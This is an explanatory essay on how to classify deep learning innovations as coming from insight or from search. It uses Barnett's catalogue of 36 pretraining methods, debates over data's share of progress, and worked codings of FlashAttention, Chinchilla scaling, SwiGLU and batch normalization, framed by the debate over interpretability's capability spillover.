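# Classifying deep learning innovations as insight-driven or search-driven

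## What is being classified, and why the answer matters

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train large neural networks on data instead of writing rules by hand. Its results have improved partly because developers use more computing power ("compute") for training, and partly because researchers keep finding methods that get more out of the same compute. A better method might come from someone who understands why networks behave as they do and works out what to change, or from many people trying many changes and keeping whatever scores best. Classifying an innovation as insight-driven or search-driven means deciding which of these explanations fits it better. Doing this for a whole list of innovations shows how much of the progress came from understanding and how much from search. Nobody seems to have published such a study for a full list, although several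 people have made fairly confident claims about what it would find.

This invented example is typical of the episodes that need classifying. A researcher training a small language model suspects that the numbers grow too large as they pass through the layers, and that rescaling them would help. She doesn't know where to rescale or which formula to use, so she writes twenty versions, trains each on the same data and compares them with the unmodified model. Nineteen make no difference or do harm. The other reaches the unmodified model's score after two thirds of the training. She writes a paper presenting that version and her reason for rescaling.

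One could fairly say that she understood something, because she had a reason for choosing these changes over thousands of others, and one of them worked. One could also fairly say that she searched, because her reason applied equally to all twenty versions and so can't explain why only one worked. A colleague with no theory who happened to run the same twenty would have kept the same version. Two people could give these different descriptions and still agree about everything that happened that week.

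Another description hardly mentions her. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, propose that the field's success comes from cultural evolution across the whole population of algorithms. A written method becomes a working model only if someone can code it, run it and train it, and if those stages don't fit together, the result is useless. They suggest that many important innovations mattered because they loosened this constraint, such as AutoGrad, software that automatically calculates how to adjust a network during training. On this account, the rescaling trick would spread, if it does, largely because it fits into code that other people already use, and that explanation has no obvious place in a classification that offers only insight and search.

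### Gains, candidates and credit

Each of the researcher's twenty versions is a *candidate*, a proposed change that an experiment can accept or reject. The winner is an *algorithmic gain*, an improvement in what a model achieves with a given amount of compute. It comes from a change in architecture (the layout of the network), training method, scaling recipe (how to divide compute between a bigger network and more data) or data handling. In a clear example from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy cut an existing network's error rate by 60% by modernising its training while keeping its size the same.

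Error rates on different tests are hard to compare, so researchers who measure an innovation's gains convert them into compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the result the *compute-equivalent gain*. To calculate it, researchers train two models with the same compute $C$, one with the innovation and one without. They then estimate the compute $C'$ that the model without the innovation would need to match the other's score. The gain is $C'/C$. If the model without the innovation needs 150 units of compute to match what the other achieves with 100, the gain is 1.5.

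Davidson and colleagues considered techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to training itself. In their version, a new method using compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old one using $C$, so the gain $f$ can vary with scale, and this variation often matters. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an undemanding level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. The size of a gain therefore depends on the scale and the older method used in the comparison.

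A gain is *insight-driven* if the credit goes mainly to a reason somebody had, before the deciding experiment, for expecting the change to work. It is *search-driven* if the credit goes mainly to trying many candidates and keeping what scored best. The reason must come before the experiment because anyone can think of one afterwards. Most of the difficulty in classifying gains will come from judging which of the two mainly deserves the credit.

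Existing measurements don't answer this question. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, divided progress in image recognition among compute, data and algorithms using Shapley values, a way of averaging each contributor's added value. They found that better algorithms had mattered about as much as more compute, and estimated that innovations halved the compute needed for a given result every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. But they treated algorithms as a single category and didn't estimate how much of the algorithmic progress came from insight rather than search.

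### The argument that uses the share

Much of the interest in splitting that block comes from a dispute about *interpretability*, research that explains a trained network's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Many people do this work for safety, for instance to check what a model has learned before anyone relies on it. They worry about *capability spillover*, the extent to which safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, describe how an interpretability result might directly improve a model, give somebody else the idea for an improvement, or supply tools that speed up capability researchers' experiments. Someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast might therefore prefer to keep good results private.

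One reply is that past gains came from trial and error and from scale, and that the people who made them knew very little about what happens inside a network. On this view, better understanding would add little to capabilities, so interpretability researchers can publish without much worry. If this is right, a high share of search-driven innovations is good news for them.

The general premise goes back to Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. The chess program that defeated Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems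 built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed features. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps in the short run but later holds back progress.

Sutton doesn't conclude from this that understanding networks is unhelpful. By "search" he means computation that the AI system performs, such as a chess program examining positions, whereas the researcher with her twenty versions was herself searching for a method. The knowledge he warns against is knowledge of chess, speech or vision that designers write into the system. A theory of why a network trains badly need not add any such knowledge to the network. A team could therefore find a completely general method that uses a lot of compute through insight alone, or find an intricate one full of human expertise through trial and error. Sutton does want good approximations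 to be found "by our methods, not by us", which sounds closer to what the safety argument needs, but he is discussing how an agent should make sense of the world. As far as I can tell from the logic of his essay, all of it could be true whatever the share of insight-driven innovations turned out to be.

The contrast that does concern researchers comes from Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and warns that it is his own interpretation of Olah's views. In this account, machine learning researchers mostly progress by trial and error, testing techniques on benchmarks to see which ones work. Olah hoped for "deliberate design", in which they would use interpretability tools to find out why a model works and then use that understanding to improve it. He compared the existing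 practice to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has never seen an engineer analyse a bridge may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one.

Olah accepted the trial-and-error account of past progress, but he still thought interpretability might speed up capabilities. Hubinger thinks it probably does. Olah thought it depended on whether design guided by interpretability could beat automated approaches such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries out network layouts. If it could, capabilities would accelerate, but researchers would also shift towards building systems they understood, which he expected to help safety a good deal. If it couldn't, interpretability would bring neither that benefit nor the risk. He bet that the benefit was larger than the risk.

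Some people are now trying to make deliberate design happen. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes current training as "guess-and-check" and proposes using interpretability to choose what a model learns from each example. For example, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate-speak would learn the arithmetic but not the pirate-speak. Goodfire is an interpretability company with an interest in the idea working, and it says its present techniques are limited to relatively simple behaviours. It also argues that its approach is consistent with the Bitter Lesson, because it wants to put more computation into training and avoid hard-wiring human preconceptions. Sutton's premise is therefore used to argue both for and against interpretability-guided design.

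### Why "mixed" is the hard case

Hobbhahn and Chan make a more careful version of the historical claim used to argue for publishing. They write that most capability advances came from "a mix of high-level insights and trial and error" rather than from a detailed understanding of neural networks. This is the judgement of two people who know the field, made in a blog post without a list or count of advances. They also caution that interpretability may have contributed little so far only because it lags too far behind the best models to be useful, and that this could change once it catches up.

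Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, reads the same history in almost the opposite way. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he claims that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. His example is positional encodings, the signals that tell a Transformer where each word stands in a text. Researchers studied the limitations of the early schemes and found ones that coped with much longer texts. Scaling up the old schemes would not have been enough. But Potts counts "free-form, ad hoc analyses" as interpretability, including those that draw on intuition and heuristic experimentation. By that standard, the researcher with the rescaling trick was doing interpretability when she looked at the numbers in her model. I suspect that much of Potts's disagreement with Hobbhahn and Chan is over how to classify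 work like hers.

Two categories serve an interpretability researcher poorly when she is deciding whether to publish, because the result can depend heavily on how mixed cases are counted. Suppose that of ten innovations, one came from insight alone, two from search alone and seven from a mixture. The insight-driven share is 80% if every mixture counts as insight and 10% if every mixture counts as search. Adding a "mixed" category is more accurate, but knowing that seven tenths of the innovations were mixed would help her very little with her decision.

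The categories also blur Hobbhahn and Chan's distinction between high-level insights ("the numbers are getting too large") and a detailed understanding of what a particular trained network computes. Interpretability mostly aims for the detailed understanding. If most innovations came from high-level insights, the insight-driven share would be large, but we still wouldn't know how much interpretability had contributed or could contribute.

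### What a usable classification must deliver

Classifying the researcher's case and a few dozen like it takes a list of innovations, a rule for classifying them, evidence about how each one came about, and a weight for each. The list has to be fixed before the classifying starts, since people easily remember the innovations that suit their view. The rule has to give a definite answer for a case with one reason and twenty versions, and two people who apply it separately should mostly agree. The researcher's paper shows one version and one reason, so only her notes and logs would show the nineteen failures or whether the reason came first.

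Weighting matters because innovations differ so much in size. Positional encodings are an appealing example of progress through understanding, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only a small efficiency gain from them in a small Transformer. Their test measured the compute needed to reach a fixed score, which would largely miss any benefit on the longer texts that Potts has in mind. Extrapolating from small models to 2023 levels of compute, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers supplied a factor of 352. Because successive gains multiply, it is natural to divide them by logarithms, and $\ln 352 / \ln 3360$ is about 0.72. On those figures, reclassifying that one innovation from insight-driven to search-driven would lower the insight-driven share by 72 percentage points.

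## Choosing the innovations to count

The choice of which innovations to count can change the result of the classification. FlashAttention, for example, is a program for the step in which a Transformer relates each word to the others. It gives the same result as the slower code it replaced but moves less data in and out of the chip's memory. It would belong on a list of methods that developers use, but not on a list of methods that reduce the number of arithmetic operations in training, because it saves time without reducing operations.

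Researchers have compiled lists of deep learning innovations from the documentation of named models, from a survey paper, and from experiments that measured gains. None of these researchers was trying to separate insight from search, which is partly an advantage because they had no reason to favour either.

### Three ways to draw the list

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) chose innovations by looking up which methods two well-documented models used. He then estimated how much compute it took to develop each method, because he wanted to know whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by capping researchers' compute.

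To compare companies, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) selected innovations from a long survey of large language models in *Who is leading in AI?*. They kept the 26 that came at least partly from industry and had been adopted by at least one of the ten largest documented models. The industry rule makes sense for ranking companies, but it excluded Adam, a very widely used method for adjusting a network during training, because its inventors had only academic affiliations. They also dropped methods whose origin they couldn't establish, such as restarting a run from a saved copy when the error suddenly jumps. They suspected that many developers do this without reporting it, which sounds like the sort of informal practice worth including in a study of search. They call their choices "somewhat arbitrary" and ask readers to treat the results with particular caution.

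The third kind of list contains only innovations with a measured gain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their own tests on five kinds of component, such as position encodings and optimisers (methods for adjusting the network). They took a figure from the literature for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, and left tokenizers (programs that cut text into units) and data out of their totals because the estimates were too uncertain. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, picked major innovations of the past decade and sorted them by whether they help at every scale or mainly at large scale. Such lists provide a weight for each innovation, but they tend to be short. An undated forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested six innovations when the field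 has produced more than 40. One of the paper's authors replied that the paper covers only 2012 to early 2023. That explains many of the omissions, but not the omission of fill-in-the-middle training, which Barnett dates to July 2022.

A list of the methods used in named models seems the best starting point for classifying innovations. Another person can check whether a model used a method, and nobody has to decide which innovations were "major", a judgement that probably favours the ones with a good story behind them.

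### Barnett's 36 innovations

Barnett chose Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were state-of-the-art open models when they came out, and their developers had described the training in detail. He also used the reports on three predecessors (LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2). He counted only methods for pretraining, the main training run on a large body of text. If a method had only inspired a modification, he included it if the developers cited it. The resulting table has 36 rows in six categories.

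| Category | Rows | Marked as mathematically equivalent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 0 | Transformer |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 0 | Removing duplicated lines |
| Efficiencies | 7 | 4 | FlashAttention |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data |
| Scaling training | 9 | 9 | Splitting a model across many chips |
| Training | 6 | 0 | AdamW optimiser |

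For each row, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, where the paper gave enough detail. The Transformer paper used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations on one machine with eight chips. A 2024 paper on predicting several words ahead used the most, $3.85 \times 10^{23}$ operations, almost 10,000 times as many as the Transformer paper. The compute was negligible for nine rows.

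A large compute figure may reflect a test at scale rather than a search through many candidates. Thirteen rows are more efficient ways of doing mathematically equivalent calculations, and one of them, a method of splitting each layer's arithmetic across chips, used about 1,700 times as much compute as the Transformer paper. Eight of the nine negligible rows are also among the 13, and the ninth is SentencePiece, a tokenizer. Testing such efficiency methods may take a huge number of chips for a short time, because engineers need to check speed at scale but don't need to find out whether the trained model will be good.

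One coder might count all 13 as insight-driven because their inventors derived them. Nobody had to train twenty versions and keep the one with the lowest *loss* (the model's error in predicting text), since the loss was mathematically guaranteed to stay the same. The insight-driven share is then already 13/36, or 36%, before anyone has judged the other 23 rows. Another coder might exclude the 13 because they don't change the model's output, leaving 23 items. If both coders then agree that six of the 23 were insight-driven, the first reports 19/36, or 53%, and the second 6/23, or 26%.

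The definition of an algorithmic gain doesn't settle what counts as compute, so both coders can appeal to it. FlashAttention provides a gain if compute means hours on a particular chip, but not if it means arithmetic operations. Someone has to choose between these meanings in advance. The case for classifying FlashAttention as insight-driven is also weaker than it looks, because equivalence guarantees that the loss stays the same but doesn't guarantee that the calculation runs faster. Barnett's catalogue would look the same if an engineer had derived fifty equivalent arrangements of the calculation, timed them all and kept the fastest.

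It is useful to report the 13 separately whatever the coder decides. They required an understanding of chips and algebra, so even if every one was pure insight, they would be little evidence about whether studying the inside of trained networks speeds up progress.

None of the 13 appears among Cottier and colleagues' 26 innovations. A coder who applied the same rule to both lists would therefore start at 36% with one and at zero with the other.

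### What counts as one item

Barnett's catalogue lists two ideas twice. Fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply a missing passage from the text on either side, has one row for the 2022 paper that introduced it and another for DeepSeek's validation in 2024. Predicting several words ahead has one row for the original paper and another for DeepSeek's version. Separate rows suited Barnett's purpose of adding up research compute, since each team used some, but they don't suit a count of where ideas came from. Merging each pair leaves 34 items and raises the share of reformulations slightly, to 38%. If the coder excludes the reformulations, merging lowers the two ideas' combined share from 4 of 23 items (17%) to 2 of 21 (10%).

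Merging two papers into one row can also combine different kinds of evidence. The first team might have had a reason to expect the method to work, while DeepSeek may mainly have checked that it did. The merged row should list both papers, and the coder has to know which experiment to base the classification on.

The Transformer is harder to count. Barnett gives it one row, while Cottier and colleagues list three items from the same paper: the general architecture, its wave-like position encodings, and its division into an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Using three items instead of one in Barnett's catalogue, with the reformulations excluded, would raise the paper's share from 1/23 (4%) to 3/25 (12%). Cottier and colleagues also list a later variant of the Transformer and three training tasks applied to it. These seven items make up 27% of their list, but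 counting them all as "the Transformer" would reduce that share to 1/20 (5%).

Measuring the parts separately doesn't remove the problem, because a part's measured value depends on the other parts around it. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separately measured gains on the way from an LSTM to a modern Transformer and got 21.7, but the whole change gave only 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T. Splitting an item can therefore credit its parts with a larger combined gain than the whole produced.

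Deciding where an innovation begins can be just as hard. One example is pre-normalization, which means rescaling the numbers before a Transformer layer processes them rather than after. Cottier and colleagues credited a 2019 paper, the earliest use in a Transformer they could find. Other developers cited GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the GPT-2 paper cited earlier work on computer vision. Cottier and colleagues treated the vision method as a distinct innovation because it was used in a different kind of network. A coder who accepts this will ask why somebody expected the method to work in a Transformer, and "it worked in vision" is a possible answer, whereas a coder who starts from the vision paper will look for a different reason, held by different people.

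### What the lists leave out

These lists include only reported successes. Barnett notes that his compute figures omit unsuccessful experiments and early exploration, so they are lower bounds on the compute researchers used. Omitting failures matters more for classification. The researcher's nineteen failed formulas would be missing, and so would a colleague's elegant theory that led nowhere. Without both kinds of failure, the lists can't show whether candidates backed by a reason succeeded more often than candidates without one.

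Barnett also counts only the paper that introduced a method, leaving out the work it built on and any later papers showing that it still worked in larger models. So if one person's theory inspired another person's successful tinkering, the catalogue includes only the tinkering.

Secret methods are missing from the count. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about their training than Meta and DeepSeek did, and their innovations could have come about quite differently. The open developers' papers are also a biased source, since developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3.

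Barnett leaves out post-training, which is everything done to a model after the main training run. Cottier and colleagues include some of it, such as learning from human feedback. Barnett's omission has become more serious as developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. A share calculated from pretraining methods describes an older part of the field's work.

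### The dispute over data

Four of the rows in Barnett's catalogue concern data and tokenization. Two of these are tokenization methods, and only the other two (6% of the catalogue) are about choosing training data. The catalogue could therefore have a large gap in data selection.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much of pretraining progress comes from data. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. With $10^{19}$ operations of training compute, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain over the oldest. On a logarithmic scale, data's share of the combined gain is $\ln 12 / (\ln 12 + \ln 3.7)$, or about 66%.

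That share is less certain than it looks. Multiplying the two gains gives 44, but when Patel and Han changed data and recipe together, they found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over the six years. They describe the two sources as mostly independent because simple additive effects explain 88% of the variation in test scores, but that doesn't mean the compute savings multiply. They also warn that small models may benefit more from careful filtering than large ones, and that the main value of many model improvements was to make larger training runs possible, which their experiment couldn't measure.

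Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already made the case its title states by comparing models' training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds this only partly convincing, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

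Gundlach and colleagues' results may understate how much better data has helped. Their total, which leaves out data, is smaller than an earlier estimate of 22,000 by a factor of only 6.5, and that factor has to cover data and everything else they missed. Fogelson, one of the group, has warned against reading much into it. They measured loss rather than performance on tasks, and better data could help a lot with tasks while barely lowering loss on a fixed text.

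Sometimes even informed people can't tell whether an improvement came from data or method. According to the forum comment on open data, DeepMind's 2021 Gopher model used roughly a tenth of the compute of two open model families from 2023 to reach the same score on one common-sense test. The commenter saw no obvious algorithm in the Gopher paper that would explain this. Someone else replied that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books, and that undisclosed methods or better tuning could also explain the difference.

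The evidence supports attributing a large share of the gains in small models to data, but it doesn't settle data's share in the largest models. Even a low estimate is too large to ignore. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at larger scales in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. A factor of 3 is still more than the largest gain from any single post-2017 component in their own tests, which was 1.87.

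Leaving out data improvements probably also biases the result towards insight. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past data improvements look like things one could find by training on different data and seeing how well the model performs. He was talking about what automated researchers could do, not how people made the improvements, so his remark is a reason to include them in the list but not to classify them as search-driven in advance.

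### Fixing the list before coding

Nobody seems to have published a procedure for choosing which innovations to classify as insight-driven or search-driven. The steps below combine rules from Barnett and from Cottier and colleagues with fixes for the problems above.

1. Write down the period, the stages of training to cover, and whether "compute" means operations or chip time. This decides whether the mathematically equivalent methods belong in the main count. If they don't, keep them in a separate one.
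2. Name the models and take every method that their technical reports say they used, including academic work. Go through the sections on data as carefully as the sections on architecture.
3. Treat a change as one item if developers can swap it out while keeping the rest of the system. Merge an idea with its later adoptions. Where people could reasonably disagree, as with the Transformer, prepare a lumped and a split version of the list.
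4. For each item, record the earliest paper that applied the method to this kind of network, and any earlier source it cites. Keep a log of rejected items with the reason for each rejection, and don't reject an item merely because its origin is obscure.
5. Have someone who won't do the coding compile the list, then date it and freeze it. If a coder later remembers a missing innovation, put it in a supplement and report the share with and without it.

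## Rules for coding an innovation

Once the list is frozen, someone has to classify each item. A single question isn't enough for cases like the rescaling trick, where the researcher had a reason and also tried twenty versions. It is better to ask several questions separately and record every answer. Researchers already use each of the five questions below as a standard somewhere, but nobody seems to have combined them to code a list of innovations.

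### Five questions

*Origin* concerns whether a reason about mechanism prompted the candidate. The reason has to identify something in the network, the chip or the data that would cause the improvement, as when the LSTM's inventors worked out why training signals fade over long sequences and designed a network that preserved them. "It worked in vision" doesn't qualify. Hubinger's contrast between trial and error and deliberate design mainly concerns origin. A coder needs a document from before the deciding experiment, such as a proposal, a notebook entry or a message to a colleague. The paper's introduction isn't enough, because it presents the reason as the starting point even if the authors thought of it after the experiment.

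Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain that papers, including their own, often present speculation as explanation. Steinhardt, for example, had written that having many irrelevant features gives an attacker more room to fool a model, but had run no experiment on the number of features. They prefer the approach of the 2014 paper on dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. The paper speculates at length about a connection with sexual reproduction, but keeps this in a section labelled "Motivation". A coder can then record what inspired the method without having to decide whether the speculation is true.

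*Advance prediction* is whether anyone predicted the effect before the test. A prediction of how much a change will help, or which of twenty versions will win, deserves more credit than a prediction only that the change will help. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (Queiruga, 2026) points to a strict form of this standard in scientific software, where programmers derive how quickly a calculation's error should shrink as the calculation gets finer, then check that their program's error shrinks at that rate. The evidence is a dated prediction, preferably with a number in it. Coders should not count hopes, because someone trying changes at random also hopes each one will work.

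*Breadth* is the number of alternatives that people tried, including the ones they abandoned. Only logs show this reliably, and a coder who counts the experiments in the paper will usually undercount. Lipton and Steinhardt similarly ask authors to show which of their changes produced the gain. They cite a 2018 study which found that published improvements in language modelling, which their inventors had credited to new architectures, came from better tuning of the settings. When every model got equal tuning, ordinary LSTMs did best. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much compute they used for each unit they reported.

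The *counterfactual* question is whether search without the idea would have found the same thing at a feasible cost. If a fraction $p$ of candidates would work and each test costs $c$, finding the first success by independent random trials costs $c/p$ on average. With one success in 2,000 and tests at \$50 each, that is \$100,000, which a large AI company could easily afford but most students could not. The coder therefore has to fix a budget beforehand. Barnett similarly works out how many of his 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. Limiting them to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half. But those researchers already had the idea, so his figures help estimate $c$ but not $p$. An easy mistake is to imagine a search through a set that already contains the answer, such as the researcher's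 twenty formulas.

*Surviving explanation* concerns whether the stated reason has held up. The evidence has to be an experiment that could have contradicted the reason, since a reason can become famous without anyone testing it. Lipton and Steinhardt's main example is batch normalization, a method of standardising the numbers inside a network. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) credited the method with reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in each layer's inputs as the layers before it learn. They never specified how to measure this change, yet another paper from the same year called it "well known" that the shift makes networks hard to train.

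### Four innovations coded

In the table, 1 means the evidence favours insight, 0 means it favours search, and a dash means the evidence is missing or the question doesn't apply. FlashAttention and the Chinchilla scaling rule are both in Barnett's catalogue. SwiGLU is a design for the part of a Transformer layer that processes each word separately.

| | FlashAttention | Chinchilla scaling | SwiGLU | Batch normalization |
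|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1: analysis of memory traffic | ½: size and data both limit a model | 0: no reason given | 1: internal covariate shift |
| Advance prediction | 1: traffic can be counted first | 1: the fitted curve predicted a larger run | 0: none stated | ½: direction only |
| Breadth | – | 0: a large sweep of runs | ½: eight designs | – |
| Counterfactual | 1: search very unlikely to find it | ½: depends on the kind of search | 0: cheap to find | ½: many similar methods work |
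| Surviving explanation | 1: direct measurement can confirm it | ½: describes without explaining | – | 0: failed its main tests |

FlashAttention is the easiest innovation to classify. For a text of $N$ words, an ordinary attention program writes an $N \times N$ table of scores to the chip's main memory and reads it back. Each input has $N \times d$ numbers, where $d$ is often 64 or 128. With $N = 4096$ and $d = 64$, the table has about 16.8 million entries, 64 times as many as each input. An engineer can therefore work out, before running anything, that the table accounts for most of the reads and writes. Processing the table in blocks that fit into the chip's small, fast memory avoids storing all of it. The program then has to read some inputs more than once, but the engineer can count those extra reads in advance too.

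Random edits to an attention program would be very unlikely to produce FlashAttention. Attention converts each row of scores into proportions, which requires the total for the whole row, so a program that processes one block at a time has to keep correcting a running total. Nearly any other edit gives wrong answers. Rabe and Staats had published another mathematically equivalent way of calculating attention in 2021, a year before FlashAttention. This suggests that the field didn't depend on one team, but not that search would have been enough, because their method also looks like a derivation. Breadth gets a dash because readers would need the developers' logs to learn how many arrangements they timed.

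Chinchilla scaling comes from a 2022 DeepMind project that trained a large set of models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The researchers fitted a formula to the results, which Queiruga writes as

$$L(D,P) = E + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$L$ is the loss, $P$ is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model, and $D$ is the amount of text. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The researchers had to estimate $E$, $A$, $B$ and the two exponents from the runs. Training compute $C$ is roughly proportional to $P \times D$, and minimising the loss for a fixed $C$ gives $P \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and $D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. The two exponents were roughly equal, so a developer with more compute should increase the model and the text at about the same rate.

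The formula implied that DeepMind's earlier Gopher model was much too big for the amount of text it was trained on. The researchers then used about the same compute to train a model a quarter of the size on far more text, and it did better. This earns full marks for advance prediction because they predicted the result of a large run from smaller ones. Their account of the mechanism is much weaker. The formula assumes that a small model and a shortage of text each limit performance, but it doesn't explain why the loss falls at the rate it does. The counterfactual is hard to judge because trying different sizes at full scale would have taken far too much compute, but someone with a grid of small runs and no formula might have noticed the same tendency.

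### SwiGLU and its later explanations

After attention, an ordinary Transformer layer multiplies each word's vector $x$ by a learned matrix, applies a simple curve called an activation function, and multiplies by a second matrix. A gated version computes two products from $x$, applies the curve to one of them and multiplies the results together, number by number. For SwiGLU this is

$$(\text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV)\,W_2,$$

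where Swish is the curve and $\otimes$ means number-by-number multiplication.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared five gated designs with three ungated ones. He made the gated layers narrower, 2,048 units instead of 3,072, so that the extra matrix didn't add parameters or computation. Every gated design reached a lower loss than every ungated one. If gating made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in 56. Shazeer gives no reason for the result and writes, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

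His results also give very little reason to prefer SwiGLU to the other gated designs, any of which could reasonably have become the standard. In pre-training, a variant called GEGLU scored 1.633 and SwiGLU 1.636 (lower is better), and in shorter repeated runs they differed by much less than the run-to-run variation. ReGLU, another gated design, had the best average on one set of language tests and SwiGLU had the best on a second set, while a version with no activation function had the most exact matches on a question-answering test.

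The comparison took little compute. At Shazeer's stated 0.15 seconds per step, the eight full pre-training runs and the 32 short ones would take about 11 days on his 32-core cluster. He started from an existing gated layer, so someone searching without that idea would have needed longer. But the formula is short, and a program that tried simple ways of combining two matrix products would probably find it early.

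Two explanations appeared in 2026. Queiruga notes that a simple ungated network builds a curve from straight pieces, whereas a gated one multiplies two products and can therefore use pieces of parabolas, which fit smooth curves better. He derived that doubling the number of parameters should divide the error by four without gating and by eight with it, or slopes of −2 and −3 on a logarithmic plot. On a one-dimensional problem he measured −2.18 and −3.12. On real data, gated networks had the steeper slope for an aircraft-wing dataset, but both kinds had a slope of −0.09 for California house prices. Queiruga warns that the effect may not dominate in large models.

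Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, attribute the benefit of gating to faster training. They studied the *condition number*, which compares the error patterns a network corrects fastest with those it corrects slowest. For very wide two-layer networks with $n$ random training examples and $d$ inputs, it grows like $n/d$ without gating and $n/d^2$ with it. The number of training steps needed is roughly proportional to the condition number, so the gated network should need fewer steps. Gating also lowered the condition number in an image model and in GPT-2. Gating made little difference to the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

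These explanations are compatible, since Queiruga asks how small an error a network can reach and Lyu and colleagues ask how quickly training gets there. Neither explains why developers should prefer SwiGLU to GEGLU. Even if both are correct, the coding stays the same, because Shazeer gave neither reason before running the experiment in the 2020 paper.

### What happened to batch normalization's explanation

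For each feature, batch normalization takes the values $y$ across the group of examples being processed, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. It then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, giving $\gamma (y-\mu)/\sigma + \beta$. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that internal covariate shift forces developers to train in small steps, and that normalizing each layer's inputs would help. With normalization, their image classifier reached its previous accuracy in a fourteenth as many training steps. The score of 1 for origin relies on their own paper, so evidence from an earlier notebook could still lower it.

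In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. After each normalization, they added random noise whose mean and spread changed at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalization, yet the noisy network trained nearly as well as an ordinary batch-normalized one and much better than the unnormalized one.

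Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shift more directly, using a layer's *gradient*, the direction in which training would adjust the layer. They calculated the gradient once with the earlier layers' old values and once with the updated values, and took the size of the difference as the shift. Batch normalization often increased this shift. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, the unnormalized version had almost no shift but still trained worse than the normalized one.

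Santurkar and colleagues propose instead that normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change. The gradient then stays reliable over a longer distance, so developers can safely take larger steps. With normalization, gradients early in training were nearly 100 times more predictable. Three other normalization methods worked about as well even though they don't keep the distribution of inputs stable, which led the researchers to say the benefit might be "somewhat serendipitous".

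An unnormalized network wouldn't train at all with the same noise added, which gives some support to the original reason for batch normalization. So shifting inputs can do harm, and batch normalization may protect a network from it without reducing the shift.

No single explanation has replaced the old one. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes batch normalization's benefit to separating a weight vector's length from its direction. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) adds that subtracting the mean stops weights from drifting towards negative values, and notes that newer designs increasingly use a normalization that omits this step. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats covariate shift and smoothing as complementary explanations, and smoothing as the easier one to test. A coder who accepts this last view might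 give ½ for survival instead of 0.

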